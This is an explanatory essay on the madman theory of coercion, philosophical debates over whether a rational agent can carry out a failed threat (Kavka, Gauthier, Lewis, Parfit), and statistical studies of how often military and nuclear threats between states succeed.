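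A leader who attacks his neighbours may both make enemies and look mad, so the reputation itself may not be what provokes other states. McManus reduced this problem by using each leader's reputation from the year before and controlling for his recent disputes, but she couldn't remove it. Saddam Hussein also has a large effect on these results, appearing in 12 of the 20 most influential observations.

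In her other test, which covers 759 disputes, the target state responded with military action of its own 42 per cent of the time. The estimates imply a rate of about 59 per cent when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness and about 35 per cent when he had a slight one, though the lower rate for slight reputations could easily be due to chance.

This evidence is much weaker, because leaders with strong reputations started only about 14 of the 759 disputes. The effect also disappears if reputation is measured as an average over five or ten years.

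The results for military power partly support McManus's explanation. A strong reputation for madness increased resistance more when the threatener's state was stronger, which makes sense if targets fear what a powerful madman will do after they give in. A slight reputation for madness helped leaders whose states had less than about 40 per cent of the two sides' combined military capabilities. But when McManus looked at who becomes a target, madness harmed weak states more than strong ones, the opposite of what she had predicted. Her tests also don't count any concessions that leaders with a reputation for madness won without a dispute.

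Experiments can separate the effect of seeming mad from that of a leader's past behaviour, because the researcher decides which participants read about a leader who seems mad. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, ran five survey experiments and found that seeming mad gave leaders limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries and significant disadvantages at home. Schwartz considers this clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier research found. People answering a survey are not deciding whether to risk a war, so the size of the advantage in a real crisis is uncertain.

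Seeming mad may make a leader's threats more effective and still leave the leader worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it raises the chance that the target complies from 40 to 50 per cent, that compliance is worth 5 to the leader, and that the leader does nothing if the target refuses. The average gain is then 0.5, and a leader who loses more than that in support at home would do better to seem sane.

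Seitz and Talmadge looked at individual cases and concluded that the strategy rarely if ever works. They found that targets often miss the signal, don't believe it or don't trust the threatener to stop. In 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to a new arrangement for Berlin and threatened war if they refused. He made drunken threats of nuclear war at dinner, and the British foreign secretary called him "a madman like Hitler capable of anything". He also moved missiles to bases near Berlin, but American intelligence largely missed them. Nixon, then vice president, met him in Moscow and decided the table-pounding was for show. Khrushchev eventually settled for a summit meeting.

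Allies and advisers can also make a wild threat less believable. When Truman said in 1950 that he had not ruled out nuclear weapons in Korea, the British prime minister flew to Washington and got him to promise consultation first. In 2017 Donald Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", while his secretary of state said there was no imminent threat of war. Trump later credited an approach people had called crazy with bringing North Korea to the bargaining table. By 2020 he had met Kim Jong-un three times, but North Korea still had its nuclear weapons. It had stopped testing them and its long-range missiles after 2017, though Seitz and Talmadge say it may not have needed more tests.

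Seitz and Talmadge's other example from Trump's first term is Iran. In 2018 he withdrew from an agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, although inspectors had certified that Iran was complying. They ask why Iran would then sign another agreement with him. This is a serious problem of assurance, but it doesn't depend on madness, since a calculating president who broke an agreement would face it too.

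Their review leaves out Hitler's gains between 1936 and 1938, probably the best evidence for the other side. As they partly concede, the US attacks on two supposed madmen, Muammar Gaddafi in 1986 and Saddam Hussein in 2003, may also reflect American power more than madness.

### American threats in 2025 and 2026

The argument returned in Trump's second term. Latham (2026) observes that tariffs and military options kept appearing and disappearing, and that the White House seemed to see unpredictability as an asset. The Bulwark's *'Madman Theory' Confronts a Real Madman* reviews a book by Boys that traces the madman theory through several administrations and suggests that Trump may have embraced it.

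The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) applies the same idea to the war with Iran. Trump repeatedly announced that peace was near and then resumed military action, which the article suggests may have been a deliberate performance by a sane leader. It adds that Nixon used the strategy selectively and in secret, whereas Trump uses it openly and regularly. Even if this interpretation is right, it doesn't show that Iran conceded anything because of the strategy. Using the strategy openly should also make it less effective, because opponents who know about the act are less likely to believe it.

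Asia Times makes a related objection. Nixon's behaviour stood out because the American government normally seemed controlled, and the Soviet leaders he wanted to frighten were cautious and feared miscalculation. Threats on social media are now so frequent that they can become noise. Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump’s Madman Act Doesn’t Work*, likewise expected the administration's policy of "strategic uncertainty" to produce no better deals than before. On trade, Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* concedes that the tariffs may have had a strategic logic but predicts that they will fail. These are judgements about events still under way, and none is a systematic test.

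Thomas Reifer, a sociologist who has written about Ellsberg and the Iran war, thinks both sides were trying to look irrational and neither was mad. In the Institute for Public Accuracy's *“Madman Theory” in War*, he says Iran was unlikely to negotiate if it suspected that talks were a pretext for further attacks. Ellsberg noticed in his study of the Pentagon Papers, the secret official history of the Vietnam War, that leaders facing defeat take desperate gambles because they care only whether they will seem to have won or lost. Reifer fears that Trump, who hates to look like a loser, could do the same in earnest.

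## Whether a rational agent can carry out a threat that has failed

Backward induction implies that a threatener that is neither mad nor bound in advance won't punish a target that has already refused. From 1978 several philosophers, thinking of nuclear weapons, asked whether a rational threatener could avoid this result simply by resolving to punish. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, counts philosophers among the strongest critics of the morality of nuclear deterrence. Some of them, such as Anthony Kenny, held that a government does wrong merely by intending to kill innocent people, even if the occasion to do so never comes.

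### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because its enemy would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka called this a special deterrent situation, and also required that the intention be very likely to deter the attack and that retaliation do roughly as much harm as the attack, or less.

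His first argument goes as follows:

1. In such a situation, it would be wrong to retaliate after an attack.
2. Intending to retaliate will very likely prevent the attack, and probably nothing else will.
3. When a catastrophe is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected results, provided that this carries only a small risk of doing something inherently evil.
4. So it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on.

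Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on a nation would kill 100 million people, that retaliation would kill another 100 million, and that intending to retaliate cuts the chance of an attack from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected number of deaths falls from 50 million without the intention to 2 million with it, even if the nation would certainly retaliate if attacked.

The conclusion contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong, which Kavka thought so obvious that philosophers rarely stated it. Someone who holds the principle, as Kenny did, has to reject the third step when forming a wicked intention is the act with the best results. Kavka replied that an intention usually matters only because of the act it leads to, whereas a deterrent intention also changes what other people do. If it works, nobody has to act on it, and the person who forms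 it may have no wish to retaliate.

Even so, Kavka thought that a rational and morally good person couldn't form this intention. A good person treats conclusive moral reasons as settling what to do, and a rational person doesn't intend to do what he thinks he has conclusive reasons not to do. A vengeful person could form the intention, so in this situation being good prevents someone from doing what is right.

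The good person could still try to make himself worse, perhaps through reeducation that leaves him caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka concluded that trying could be right. He compared it to handing the decision to a vengeful agent or a machine, except that the agent is one's own future self. A person can also bluff while he tries to change, even if bluffing might seem more promising. Kavka suspected that we would most admire someone who sincerely tried to corrupt himself and failed.

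### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, posed the problem without an enemy or a moral question. A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention, and she will know by ten in the morning whether she has the money. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

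Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests that she hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink, or sign an agreement giving everything she owns to her least favourite political party. These are forfeits of the kind Schelling described in 1956, and they would solve the problem. The contract rules them out, along with hypnosis. Her difficulty is then this:

1. A rational person can't intend to do something that she has no reason to do and a good reason not to do.
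2. By tomorrow afternoon she will have won or lost the million, so she will have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to.
3. She knows this at midnight.
4. So she can't intend to drink it, although she has a million reasons to intend to.

Kavka compared intentions to beliefs. Nobody can believe it is raining just because someone offers a reward for believing it. Reasons for acting limit what people can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe. The threatener in the running example has the same problem. It would gain 5 by intending to punish a refusal, if the target could see the intention, but would lose 2 by acting on it.

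### Gauthier's argument and Lewis's reply

In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier argued in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" that Kavka had the connection backwards. A person who has good reason to form an intention thereby has good reason to act on it. Applied to threats, the argument has four steps:

1. Intending to punish a refusal can offer the threatener the best prospects, even after allowing for the chance that the threat will fail.
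2. In that case, it is rational to form the intention.
3. If it was rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it, as long as the threatener finds itself in the situation it had foreseen.
4. So it is rational to punish the refusal, although punishing makes the threatener worse off.

If the threat in the running example fails 20 per cent of the time, making it is worth 3.6 points on average, so Gauthier's threatener intends to punish. If the threat fails, the threatener punishes, loses 2 points, and doesn't consider this a mistake. MacIntosh (1991) observes in *Retaliation Rationalized* that this challenges the central dogma that it is always rational to do what is best for oneself.

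Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, accepted the first two steps and rejected the third. Gauthier had objected that nobody can consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the actions it requires. Lewis answered that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, so he could consistently judge them differently, and he saw no reason why they should deserve the same verdict. He added that, sadly, forming the intention one should form may cause the retaliation one should not carry out.

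Lewis raised a better objection to his own view in a footnote. A person can't give himself an intention just by saying "I shall". He has to give himself something that will move him to act, such as a desire for revenge. But if he wants revenge, retaliating gives him something he wants, so it seems rational after all. Lewis replied that retaliation would satisfy only that one desire, which doesn't fit with the person's other desires.

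This reply is less decisive than Lewis's first. People often have desires that conflict with their other desires, and acting on them isn't always irrational. Lewis's argument requires the new desire to be foreign to the agent, and a person who had wanted revenge all his life might not regard it as foreign.

Lewis also considered the men in missile fields and submarines who stood ready to retaliate. If the threat was the best way to protect their country, they were its benefactors. But they were also prepared to massacre people, most of whom had no say in the attack. Lewis called such a man a strange mixture of good and evil, and left any overall verdict to those who believe in a last judgment.

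He thought the paradox was "good fun for philosophers" but had nothing to do with actual American policy. The paradox arises only if the threatener can't achieve the same result by bluffing, making retaliation automatic, or leaving the enemy unsure what will happen. The nuclear strategists had spent thirty years working on such alternatives.

### Parfit's robber

Lewis's answer doesn't help a threatener that will judge each act separately, if its target knows this. Such a threatener may therefore need to change itself, and *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) gives an example of someone who does.

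A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one if he doesn't. The man can't safely give in, because the robber may then kill the whole family to stop them telling the police about his car, but if he refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious. The man has read Schelling and has a drug at hand that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks it, tells the robber that he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. Torture doesn't work either, since the man says that it is agony and begs the robber to continue. The robber can get nothing out of him and has less reason to fear him as a witness, so he might as well leave.

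Parfit named the case "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". It supports the following argument:

1. The drug gives the family its best chance of survival, so it is rational to take it.
2. While the robber is in the house, it would be irrational for the man to make himself sane again.
3. Some of what he does under the influence of the drug is nevertheless irrational.
4. So an act can be irrational even though it comes from a state that it was rational to enter and would be irrational to leave.

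Parfit called this "rational irrationality". Gauthier rejected the third step, because the man's crazy behaviour is what convinces the robber. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) therefore changes the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The crazy behaviour now achieves nothing. The man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them. Gauthier's principle would still make these acts rational, which Parfit found very hard to believe.

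The man with the drug is the target of a threat, whereas Kavka, Gauthier and Lewis wrote mostly about the threatener. Parfit had also imagined a sane target. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The second protects himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone disposed to refuse demands whatever the threat. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second gives him a coconut.

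The threat-ignorer is in the same position as a threatener whose threat has failed. The table uses the running example's payoffs and assumes that the target would otherwise face a threatener certain to punish any refusal.

| | A threatener known to punish every refusal | A target known to refuse every threat |
|---|---|---|
| The disposition works | 5, because the target complies | 0, because nobody threatens it |
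| The agent never had the disposition | 0 | -3 |
| The disposition fails, and the agent acts on it | -2 | -10 |
| The disposition fails, and the agent drops it | 0 | -3 |

In both columns, the agent does best if the disposition works but does better to drop it once it has failed. The disposition is worth having if it fails less than 71 per cent of the time for the threatener, and less than 30 per cent (the critical risk) for the target. Under Gauthier's 1984 argument, it would then be rational for the target to refuse and lose 10 points, as well as for the threatener to punish and lose 2. If Lewis and Parfit are right, both acts are irrational, even though it was rational to acquire the dispositions to perform them.

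### Anger and pride as commitments

Anger can serve the same purpose as Parfit's drug, and most people are capable of it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in "On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises" (1987) that emotions can serve as commitments, and another economist, Robert Frank, developed the idea in *Passions within Reason* (1988). One of Frank's examples is a man whose briefcase, worth $200, is stolen. Taking the thief to court would cost him $300 in lost earnings. A thief who knows that his victim will sue only if it pays can steal the briefcase safely, but he will leave alone a man who is known to get furious about theft. Frank thought that natural selection could favour such tempers because they prevent more losses than they cause.

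Anger would solve Kavka's problem about forming the intention, because provocation makes an angry person want revenge without his having to talk himself into it. Lewis had said something similar about vengefulness, which he thought was inseparable from loyalty to one's country, at least in people like us. He didn't despise people for being vengeful, but he would not excuse nuclear retaliation on that ground.

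Pride could protect a target in the same way, but neither emotion deters anyone who doesn't notice it. Frank therefore needed evidence that people can recognise one another's dispositions. He cited research by the psychologist Paul Ekman, which suggests that some of the muscles used in facial expressions are hard to move at will. Frank and two psychologists also ran an experiment in which strangers talked for about half an hour, and then each chose privately whether to cooperate with or exploit the others. The participants predicted one another's choices better than chance.

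The experiment gives the theory some support, but it tested whether people can recognise a cooperative partner, not whether they can recognise someone who will take revenge even at great harm to himself. People can also fake anger without perfect control of their faces, and successful fakes would make real anger less useful, just as leaders who successfully pretend to be mad make real madness less useful.

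Frank also pointed to bargaining experiments in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. Many people reject small offers, even from strangers. This shows that they will pay to punish unfairness, but not that anger evolved because it deters. The tendency may have developed in small groups where people dealt with one another repeatedly and retaliation often brought later benefits by protecting a reputation. If so, people may carry the habit into situations where it brings no benefit.

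Even if Hirshleifer and Frank are right about where anger comes from, this doesn't settle the argument between Gauthier and Lewis, because evolution can favour a temper that makes people do things that are bad for them.

### What Gauthier withdrew

Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gave up much of his defence of threats, but he still held that it is sometimes rational to act against one's interests because of an earlier commitment. Suppose two farmers would both gain by helping each other harvest. The one whose crops ripen first can get help only by sincerely promising to return it, but by the time he has to keep his promise, his own crops are in and he is about to retire to Florida. Gauthier thought he should keep it anyway, because a farmer who would break the promise couldn't have made it sincerely and would have harvested alone.

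Gauthier now asked whether carrying out a commitment leaves the agent better off than if it had never made one.

| Commitment | Result of carrying it out | Result of never making it | Should the agent carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with the second harvest | Both farmers have help, at some cost | Each farmer harvests alone | Yes |
| Drinking the toxin | A million dollars and a day's illness | Nothing | Yes |
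| Punishing a refusal in the running example | -2 | 0 | No |

An agent has to carry out a threat only because it failed, whereas an agent usually has to keep a promise because it worked. When a threat fails, the threatener learns that it would have done better not to make the threat, even if the gamble looked sensible beforehand. Gauthier thought that he had ignored this knowledge in his earlier argument. A rational agent who expects to reason this way can't sincerely make a single threat of the usual kind.

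Gauthier's new test can, however, allow an agent to carry out a failed threat as part of a policy of making threats. Suppose a threatener makes ten threats, gains 40 from the eight that succeed, and loses 4 by carrying out the other two. Punishing the second refusal still leaves it far better off than if it had never adopted the policy, so the test allows it. But if it would lose 200 by carrying out one of the threats, doing so would wipe out all its gains. Gauthier called this an apocalyptic threat and concluded that no rational agent could sincerely make one. His revised theory can therefore justify a company's policy of always retaliating against price-cutting, but not the nuclear threats that the debate began with.

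He admitted that this has a drawback, since a sincere apocalyptic threat might sometimes save someone from disaster. He also suggested that the rational policy toward people who make threats may be to resist them, and that threats might be pointless among fully rational people.

The new test can require such resistance even when it has become very harmful to the target. A target that has saved 3 points on each of 20 occasions by refusing has gained 60, so under the test it should now accept a punishment of 10. Parfit objected to a version of this reasoning that Gauthier had stated in terms of dispositions. Suppose the threat-ignorer would have died long ago if he had not become one. The disposition has been good for him on the whole, so under Gauthier's rule he should let himself be blown up rather than hand over a coconut. Parfit asked why the man should die for a disposition merely because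 it had once saved his life, especially if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

Gauthier could reply that a disposition is worth acting on only while it remains useful. But that rule would let the farmer break his promise once his own crops are in, if nobody will find out, and Gauthier wanted to show that keeping such promises is rational. Parfit's objection therefore seems strong, though a target that expects many more threats has a better reason to refuse than the man on the island, because if it gives in now, its policy may no longer protect it later. Lewis and Parfit can accept this ordinary reason too.

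Gauthier also argued that people who accept his view of rationality do better than people who don't. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, applies that standard to Gauthier's theories of 1984 and 1994. He finds problems with both and argues for a theory that makes it rational to carry out threats as well as assurances. Parfit doubted that the benefits of believing a theory could show that it is true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that acting rationally requires being called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie, the belief would benefit them but still be false.

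The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's 1984 calculation was sensible only if the threatener had committed itself beforehand in a way that made punishment certain. In that case, the question whether punishing would be rational doesn't arise.

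## How often threats between states succeed

Threats between states fail more often than not, which leaves governments with the question the philosophers asked about what a threatener should do next. In Sechser's collection of 210 military threats from 1918 to 2001, the target met all the threatener's demands in 87, or 41.4 per cent. Studies that cover other kinds of coercion, or define a threat or a success differently, have found rates from 4 to 59 per cent. Much of that spread comes from the definitions.

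### What Sechser counted

Sechser's collection includes a case if one state explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened military force if it refused. The threat can be made in words or through public manoeuvres that accompany the demand, and it can come from anyone the target believes speaks for the government. Attorney General Robert Kennedy made the clearest American threat of the Cuban missile crisis in a meeting with the Soviet ambassador. Sechser includes it because the Soviets plainly believed that the president stood behind it.

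He leaves out threats against rebels, terrorist groups and international organisations. He also leaves out threats between states already at war, because Schelling's argument about the weakness of compellence concerns a threatener that still has the last chance to avoid fighting. He excludes threats without explicit demands, since they might fail only because the target misunderstood them. The collection also excludes deterrent threats and threats to defend something already seized.

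Sechser includes threats that the threatener probably didn't mean. A government may be testing whether it can win easily, with no intention of fighting. It may have decided to attack whatever the answer is, as some people said of the United States and Iraq in 2003. Or it may want a refusal as a pretext, as Austria did when it sent Serbia its ultimatum in July 1914. (Both examples fall outside the period he covers.) He includes such cases because the insincerity is often obvious only in hindsight, which the target didn't have when it made its decision. That seems right for studying what makes a threat believable, but it also lowers the success rate, because targets usually refuse threats designed to be refused.

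The number of cases also depends on how threats are counted. Each target counts as a separate case, so the Soviet threats against Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956 count as two. A single threat backing many demands counts as one case, as when Japan presented China with a long list of demands in 1936. After the First World War, Britain and France made a new threat each time they made new demands on Germany over reparations, and each threat counts separately.

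The cases are spread very unevenly across years and states. Twenty-five occurred between 1920 and 1924, many of them over borders left unsettled by the collapse of Austria-Hungary. The five-year period with the most was 1935 to 1939, while the late 1920s and early 1950s had six in total. Japan made the most threats (28) and China received the most (24). Counting each pair of threatener and target separately, 85 per cent of the targets were minor powers. The overall success rate of 41.4 per cent therefore mostly reflects large states threatening small ones, often before nuclear weapons existed.

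### What counts as success

Sechser grades the target's compliance as full, partial or none. He counts a threat as successful only if compliance was full, meaning that the target met the main substance of the demands. He records separately whether a threatener went on to take by force what it couldn't get by threatening. The threat against Iraq failed because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, even though a coalition led by the United States then drove its army out. He also doesn't credit a threat with everything that happens afterwards. Iran released its American hostages in 1981, but the American threat of force had lapsed by then, so he still counts it as a failure.

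Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann later adopted a stricter test. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book on nuclear coercion, a threat counts as a success only if the target met all the demands and the threatener didn't have to use military force to achieve its goals. Under this test, the success rate falls to a little over 30 per cent. The Soviet threat against Czechoslovakia in 1968, which the 2011 article counts as a success, is coded as a failure in the book because the Czechoslovak government complied after minor fighting.

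Neither test accounts for what the threatener gave in return, so the Cuban missile crisis is a full success in both, despite Kennedy's promises to Khrushchev. A government could also raise its success rate just by demanding less. If it demands ten things in the hope of getting six and the target grants nine, the threat counts as a failure, but a threat that wins one small demand counts as a success.

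Scholars of economic sanctions have had a fiercer version of this argument. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott judged in the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* that sanctions had succeeded, at least in part, in 34 per cent of 115 cases since 1914. They scored both how far the government imposing the sanctions got its way and how much the sanctions had contributed, so a case could count as a success even if military action also contributed. Robert Pape re-examined their 40 successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted five, which lowers the success rate to about 4 per cent. He attributed 18 to the use of force, found no sign in eight that the target had conceded, judged that six weren't cases of economic sanctions, and thought three impossible to decide.

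Most of the difference arises because the two sides asked different questions. Pape asked whether sanctions can replace military force, so he was right to exclude cases that force had settled. Hufbauer and his colleagues asked whether sanctions help, and a government that is going to threaten war anyway may care more about their answer.

### Strong threateners do worse

Sechser compared success rates across four characteristics of the threatener or its conduct.

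| The threatener | Threats | Full compliance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target did | 163 | 59 | 36.2% |
| Spent less | 47 | 28 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 6 | 18.2% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 81 | 45.8% |
| Made a show of force | 162 | 81 | 50.0% |
| Made none | 48 | 6 | 12.5% |
| Was a democracy | 65 | 26 | 40.0% |
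| Was not a democracy | 145 | 61 | 42.1% |

Chance alone would rarely produce gaps as large as those for spending, nuclear advantage and shows of force. The small gap between democracies and other states could easily be due to chance.

Each comparison looks at one characteristic and ignores everything else, so none of them shows a cause. They also overlap. A state with a nuclear advantage will usually be the bigger military spender too, and the poor record of nuclear states therefore pulls down the figure for big spenders. It isn't the whole explanation. If all 33 nuclear threats came from the bigger spender, taking them out would leave 53 successes in 130, or 41 per cent, still well below the 59.6 per cent for the smaller spenders. (Sechser's own explanation, that targets have more reason to stand firm against a powerful state, belongs with the other reasons for refusal.)

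Threats by elected leaders don't succeed more often than threats by other leaders, although they should if audience costs weigh more heavily on elected leaders. Sechser takes this, together with the strong result for shows of force, as a reason to doubt that publicly staking one's reputation works better than spending money on a mobilisation.

The figures for shows of force are consistent with the view that threats need backing. Calling up troops costs money and moves a government closer to war, so a government that was only bluffing would be less willing to do it. But a government that cares a great deal about the outcome is more likely both to mobilise and to fight, so the target may be responding to how much the government cares, which the mobilisation merely reveals. The table therefore doesn't show that a government with no intention of fighting would quadruple its chances by parading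 its army.

### The dispute over nuclear weapons

Sechser's 18.2 per cent success rate for threateners with a nuclear advantage contradicts what some other political scientists have found. Beardsley and Asal's *Winning with the Bomb* (2009) found that in international crises from 1945 to 2000, nuclear states were more likely to prevail over states without nuclear weapons, and that such crises were shorter. Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) examined crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, using 52 pairs of states from 20 crises. Kroenig drew on the theory of brinkmanship to argue that a state with the larger arsenal can do more damage than it would suffer, so it should be willing to run a greater risk of war, and its opponent should give way first. His later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, found that the superior states were over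 ten times more likely than the inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

Sechser and Fuhrmann found no evidence that nuclear weapons make threats more likely to succeed. By their stricter test, threats from nuclear states succeeded 20 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for threats from other states. Where only the threatener had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 per cent, against 33 per cent for the rest. After allowing for conventional military strength, the stakes, past conflict and shows of force, their statistical model predicted a 29 per cent chance of success for a nuclear threatener and 41 per cent for a non-nuclear one, but the gap was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They also found no benefit from nuclear weapons when they counted warheads, used warhead ratios, restricted the data to the years after 1945 or relaxed the definition of success.

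They explain this by arguing that a nuclear weapon is of little use to a state trying to take something from another. It can't capture a town intact or rescue a hostage, and a state strong enough to have the bomb usually has conventional forces that can. Using it would also bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies, and the state has little reason to accept these consequences because its survival is seldom at stake. In their view, brinkmanship doesn't solve the problem, because leaders seldom try it.

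They report that nuclear states made a show of force in 78 per cent of their threats and other states in 74 per cent, and conclude that nuclear weapons don't embolden states to take risks. This test is weak, because moving a few conventional warships counts as a show of force but is little evidence of willingness to risk a nuclear war. Their list of cases is better evidence. Among the 41 failed threats by nuclear states, they find significant nuclear brinkmanship in only two crises, between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and between India and Pakistan in 2001–02.

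Part of the disagreement comes from the data the two sides use. Beardsley and Asal took their crises from the International Crisis Behavior database, as did Kroenig, and about 85 per cent of the crises in it contain no coercive threat. The database counts the Congolese hostage crisis of 1964, when Belgian paratroopers flew in on American aircraft to rescue civilians from rebels, as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, because the Soviet Union had denounced the operation. The Soviets conceded nothing, and the United States had not asked them to. Many studies also count the Gulf War of 1991 as a crisis that the United States won, although the war took place only because Iraq had rejected the American ultimatum.

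Both findings could be true, because nuclear states may well get more of what they want from crises even if their threats seldom work, either by fighting or because their opponents are careful with them. Sechser and Fuhrmann's figures are useful for deciding whether to give in to a threat, while the figures on crisis outcomes are useful for deciding whether to get into a quarrel with a nuclear state.

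Sechser and Fuhrmann's figures have their own weakness, because a threat by a state with nuclear weapons need not be a nuclear threat. South Africa, which didn't admit to having built nuclear weapons until 1993, accounts for six of the 41 failures, all demands that its neighbours stop supporting the African National Congress. Israel, which has never officially acknowledged having any, accounts for another five. Neither state has a success on the list. Without these 11 cases, the success rate for nuclear states rises from 20 to 25 per cent, which is still lower than the rate for other states.

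The list also counts some refusals several times. France, Britain and the United States jointly pressed the Bosnian Serbs to accept a peace plan in 1993, and the list counts that one refusal as three failures. The ten successes similarly come from only seven crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann report that their results hardly change if they count only the leading state in each coalition.

In 2024 Downes and Glaser, in *Compelling with the Bomb*, narrowed the question to threats that actually involved nuclear weapons. They required a demand for a change in the status quo, together with an explicit or tacit threat to use a nuclear weapon, and found only ten such threats since 1945, in nine cases. They consider three of them plausible successes, a rate of 30 per cent:

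- the American threat against Japan in 1945;
- the American threat over the missiles in Cuba in 1962, where they think both sides achieved something;
- the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969.

There are so few cases that reclassifying one changes the success rate by ten percentage points, and the classifications are open to argument. Sechser and Fuhrmann list the Soviet demand in 1969 that China negotiate over their border as a failure, because China complied only after minor combat, but elsewhere in the same book they call Soviet nuclear coercion in that crisis apparently successful. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that studies have found nuclear weapons to have no effect on crises, a limited effect or a substantial one. It argues that this is unsurprising, because nuclear crises differ so much that the choice of cases and coding can decide the answer.

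### How strength can look like weakness

Even perfect coding would not remove selection effects. Researchers only see the threats that someone chose to make and that nobody forestalled by giving in early, and this can make strength appear to have the opposite of its real effect.

Suppose a strong state and a weak state each have 100 disputes, with the same mix of opponents. In 40 of the disputes the opponent would lose little by conceding, and in the other 60 it would lose a lot. A concession is worth 5 to either state. If a threat fails, the state carries it out. The strong state then gets -2, as in the running example, and the weak state gets -5 because it suffers more in a war.

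Suppose also that the strong state is better at coercing every opponent. When it makes a threat, the easy opponents always comply and the hard ones comply 35 per cent of the time. For the weak state, the figures are 60 and 10 per cent.

The easy opponents know they would give in to the strong state, so they concede as soon as the dispute begins, and the strong state never has to threaten them. It does threaten the hard ones, because a threat with a 35 per cent chance of success is worth 0.35 × 5 − 0.65 × 2, or 0.45, which is better than making no threat. The weak state needs more than an even chance of success to make a threat worthwhile, so it threatens only the easy opponents, who comply 60 per cent of the time.

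| | Strong state | Weak state |
|---|---|---|
| 40 easy opponents | All concede without a threat | It threatens all 40, and 24 comply |
| 60 hard opponents | It threatens all 60, and 21 comply | It makes no threats |
| Success rate of the threats on record | 35% | 60% |
| Disputes won out of 100 | 61 | 24 |

A researcher with a complete and accurate list of threats would find that the weak state succeeds far more often, although the strong state did better against both kinds of opponent and won more than twice as many disputes. These rates were chosen to be close to Sechser's 36.2 and 59.6 per cent. The similarity doesn't show that selection produced his figures, but it does mean that those figures alone can't show that military strength makes threats less effective.

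The same reasoning suggests that characteristics known before a crisis should not predict whether a threat succeeds. States already know roughly how large each army is, who has nuclear weapons and who has to face voters, and they take this into account when they decide whether to start a dispute and whether to stay in it. An opponent that still refuses a much stronger state must have some unusual reason to hold out, and that reason tends to cancel the stronger state's advantage. James Fearon showed that by this logic even an alliance, which ought to strengthen deterrence, can be associated with its failure, because an attacker that presses on against a well-protected country had already taken that protection into account. Events during the crisis can predict success because they give states new information that can still change their decisions.

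In Sechser's four comparisons, strength and nuclear weapons are associated with failure, democracy makes no difference, and mobilising troops after making the demand is associated with success. A selection effect would produce this pattern, but other causes could too.

### Attempts to correct for selection

Sechser and Fuhrmann say the ideal test would be an experiment that assigned nuclear weapons to states at random. Instead, they checked whether nuclear states had made harder demands. They counted demands for territory or a change of leader as high-stakes, and found that these made up 51 per cent of demands by nuclear states and 72 per cent of those by other states. They also tested high-stakes and low-stakes crises separately and found no consistent nuclear advantage in either.

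Their measure of the stakes is crude. It counts any dispute over territory as high stakes, however small the territory, but not the American demand in 2001 that Afghanistan hand over the leaders of al-Qaeda. They add that many of the failed threats demanded things the target could easily have given up, such as the crew of the USS *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea captured in 1968. But North Korea took some risk by refusing, so its government presumably thought something important was at stake, even if it was nothing material.

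They also used a model that jointly estimates how likely a threat is and how likely it is to succeed. This is meant to allow for nuclear states that get their way without having to threaten anyone. Again, nuclear weapons made no significant difference. The method improves on comparing rates, but it still can't identify quiet concessions. In the example, the 40 opponents who gave way to the strong state would appear in the data only as countries it never threatened, just like those it had no quarrel with.

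Downes and Glaser looked instead for threats that selection could not have affected. If a target did not expect a nuclear threat when it entered a crisis or a war, the threat can't have influenced its decision to enter, and a lopsided nuclear balance should then have its full effect. Their example is Japan in 1945, which had gone to war in 1941 without knowing that its enemy would have an atomic bomb. Such cases are about as close as history comes to Sechser and Fuhrmann's impossible experiment. But Japan is a poor test in other ways, because it was already losing badly, the United States had used the bomb as well as threatening to use it, and the Soviet Union declared war in the same week.

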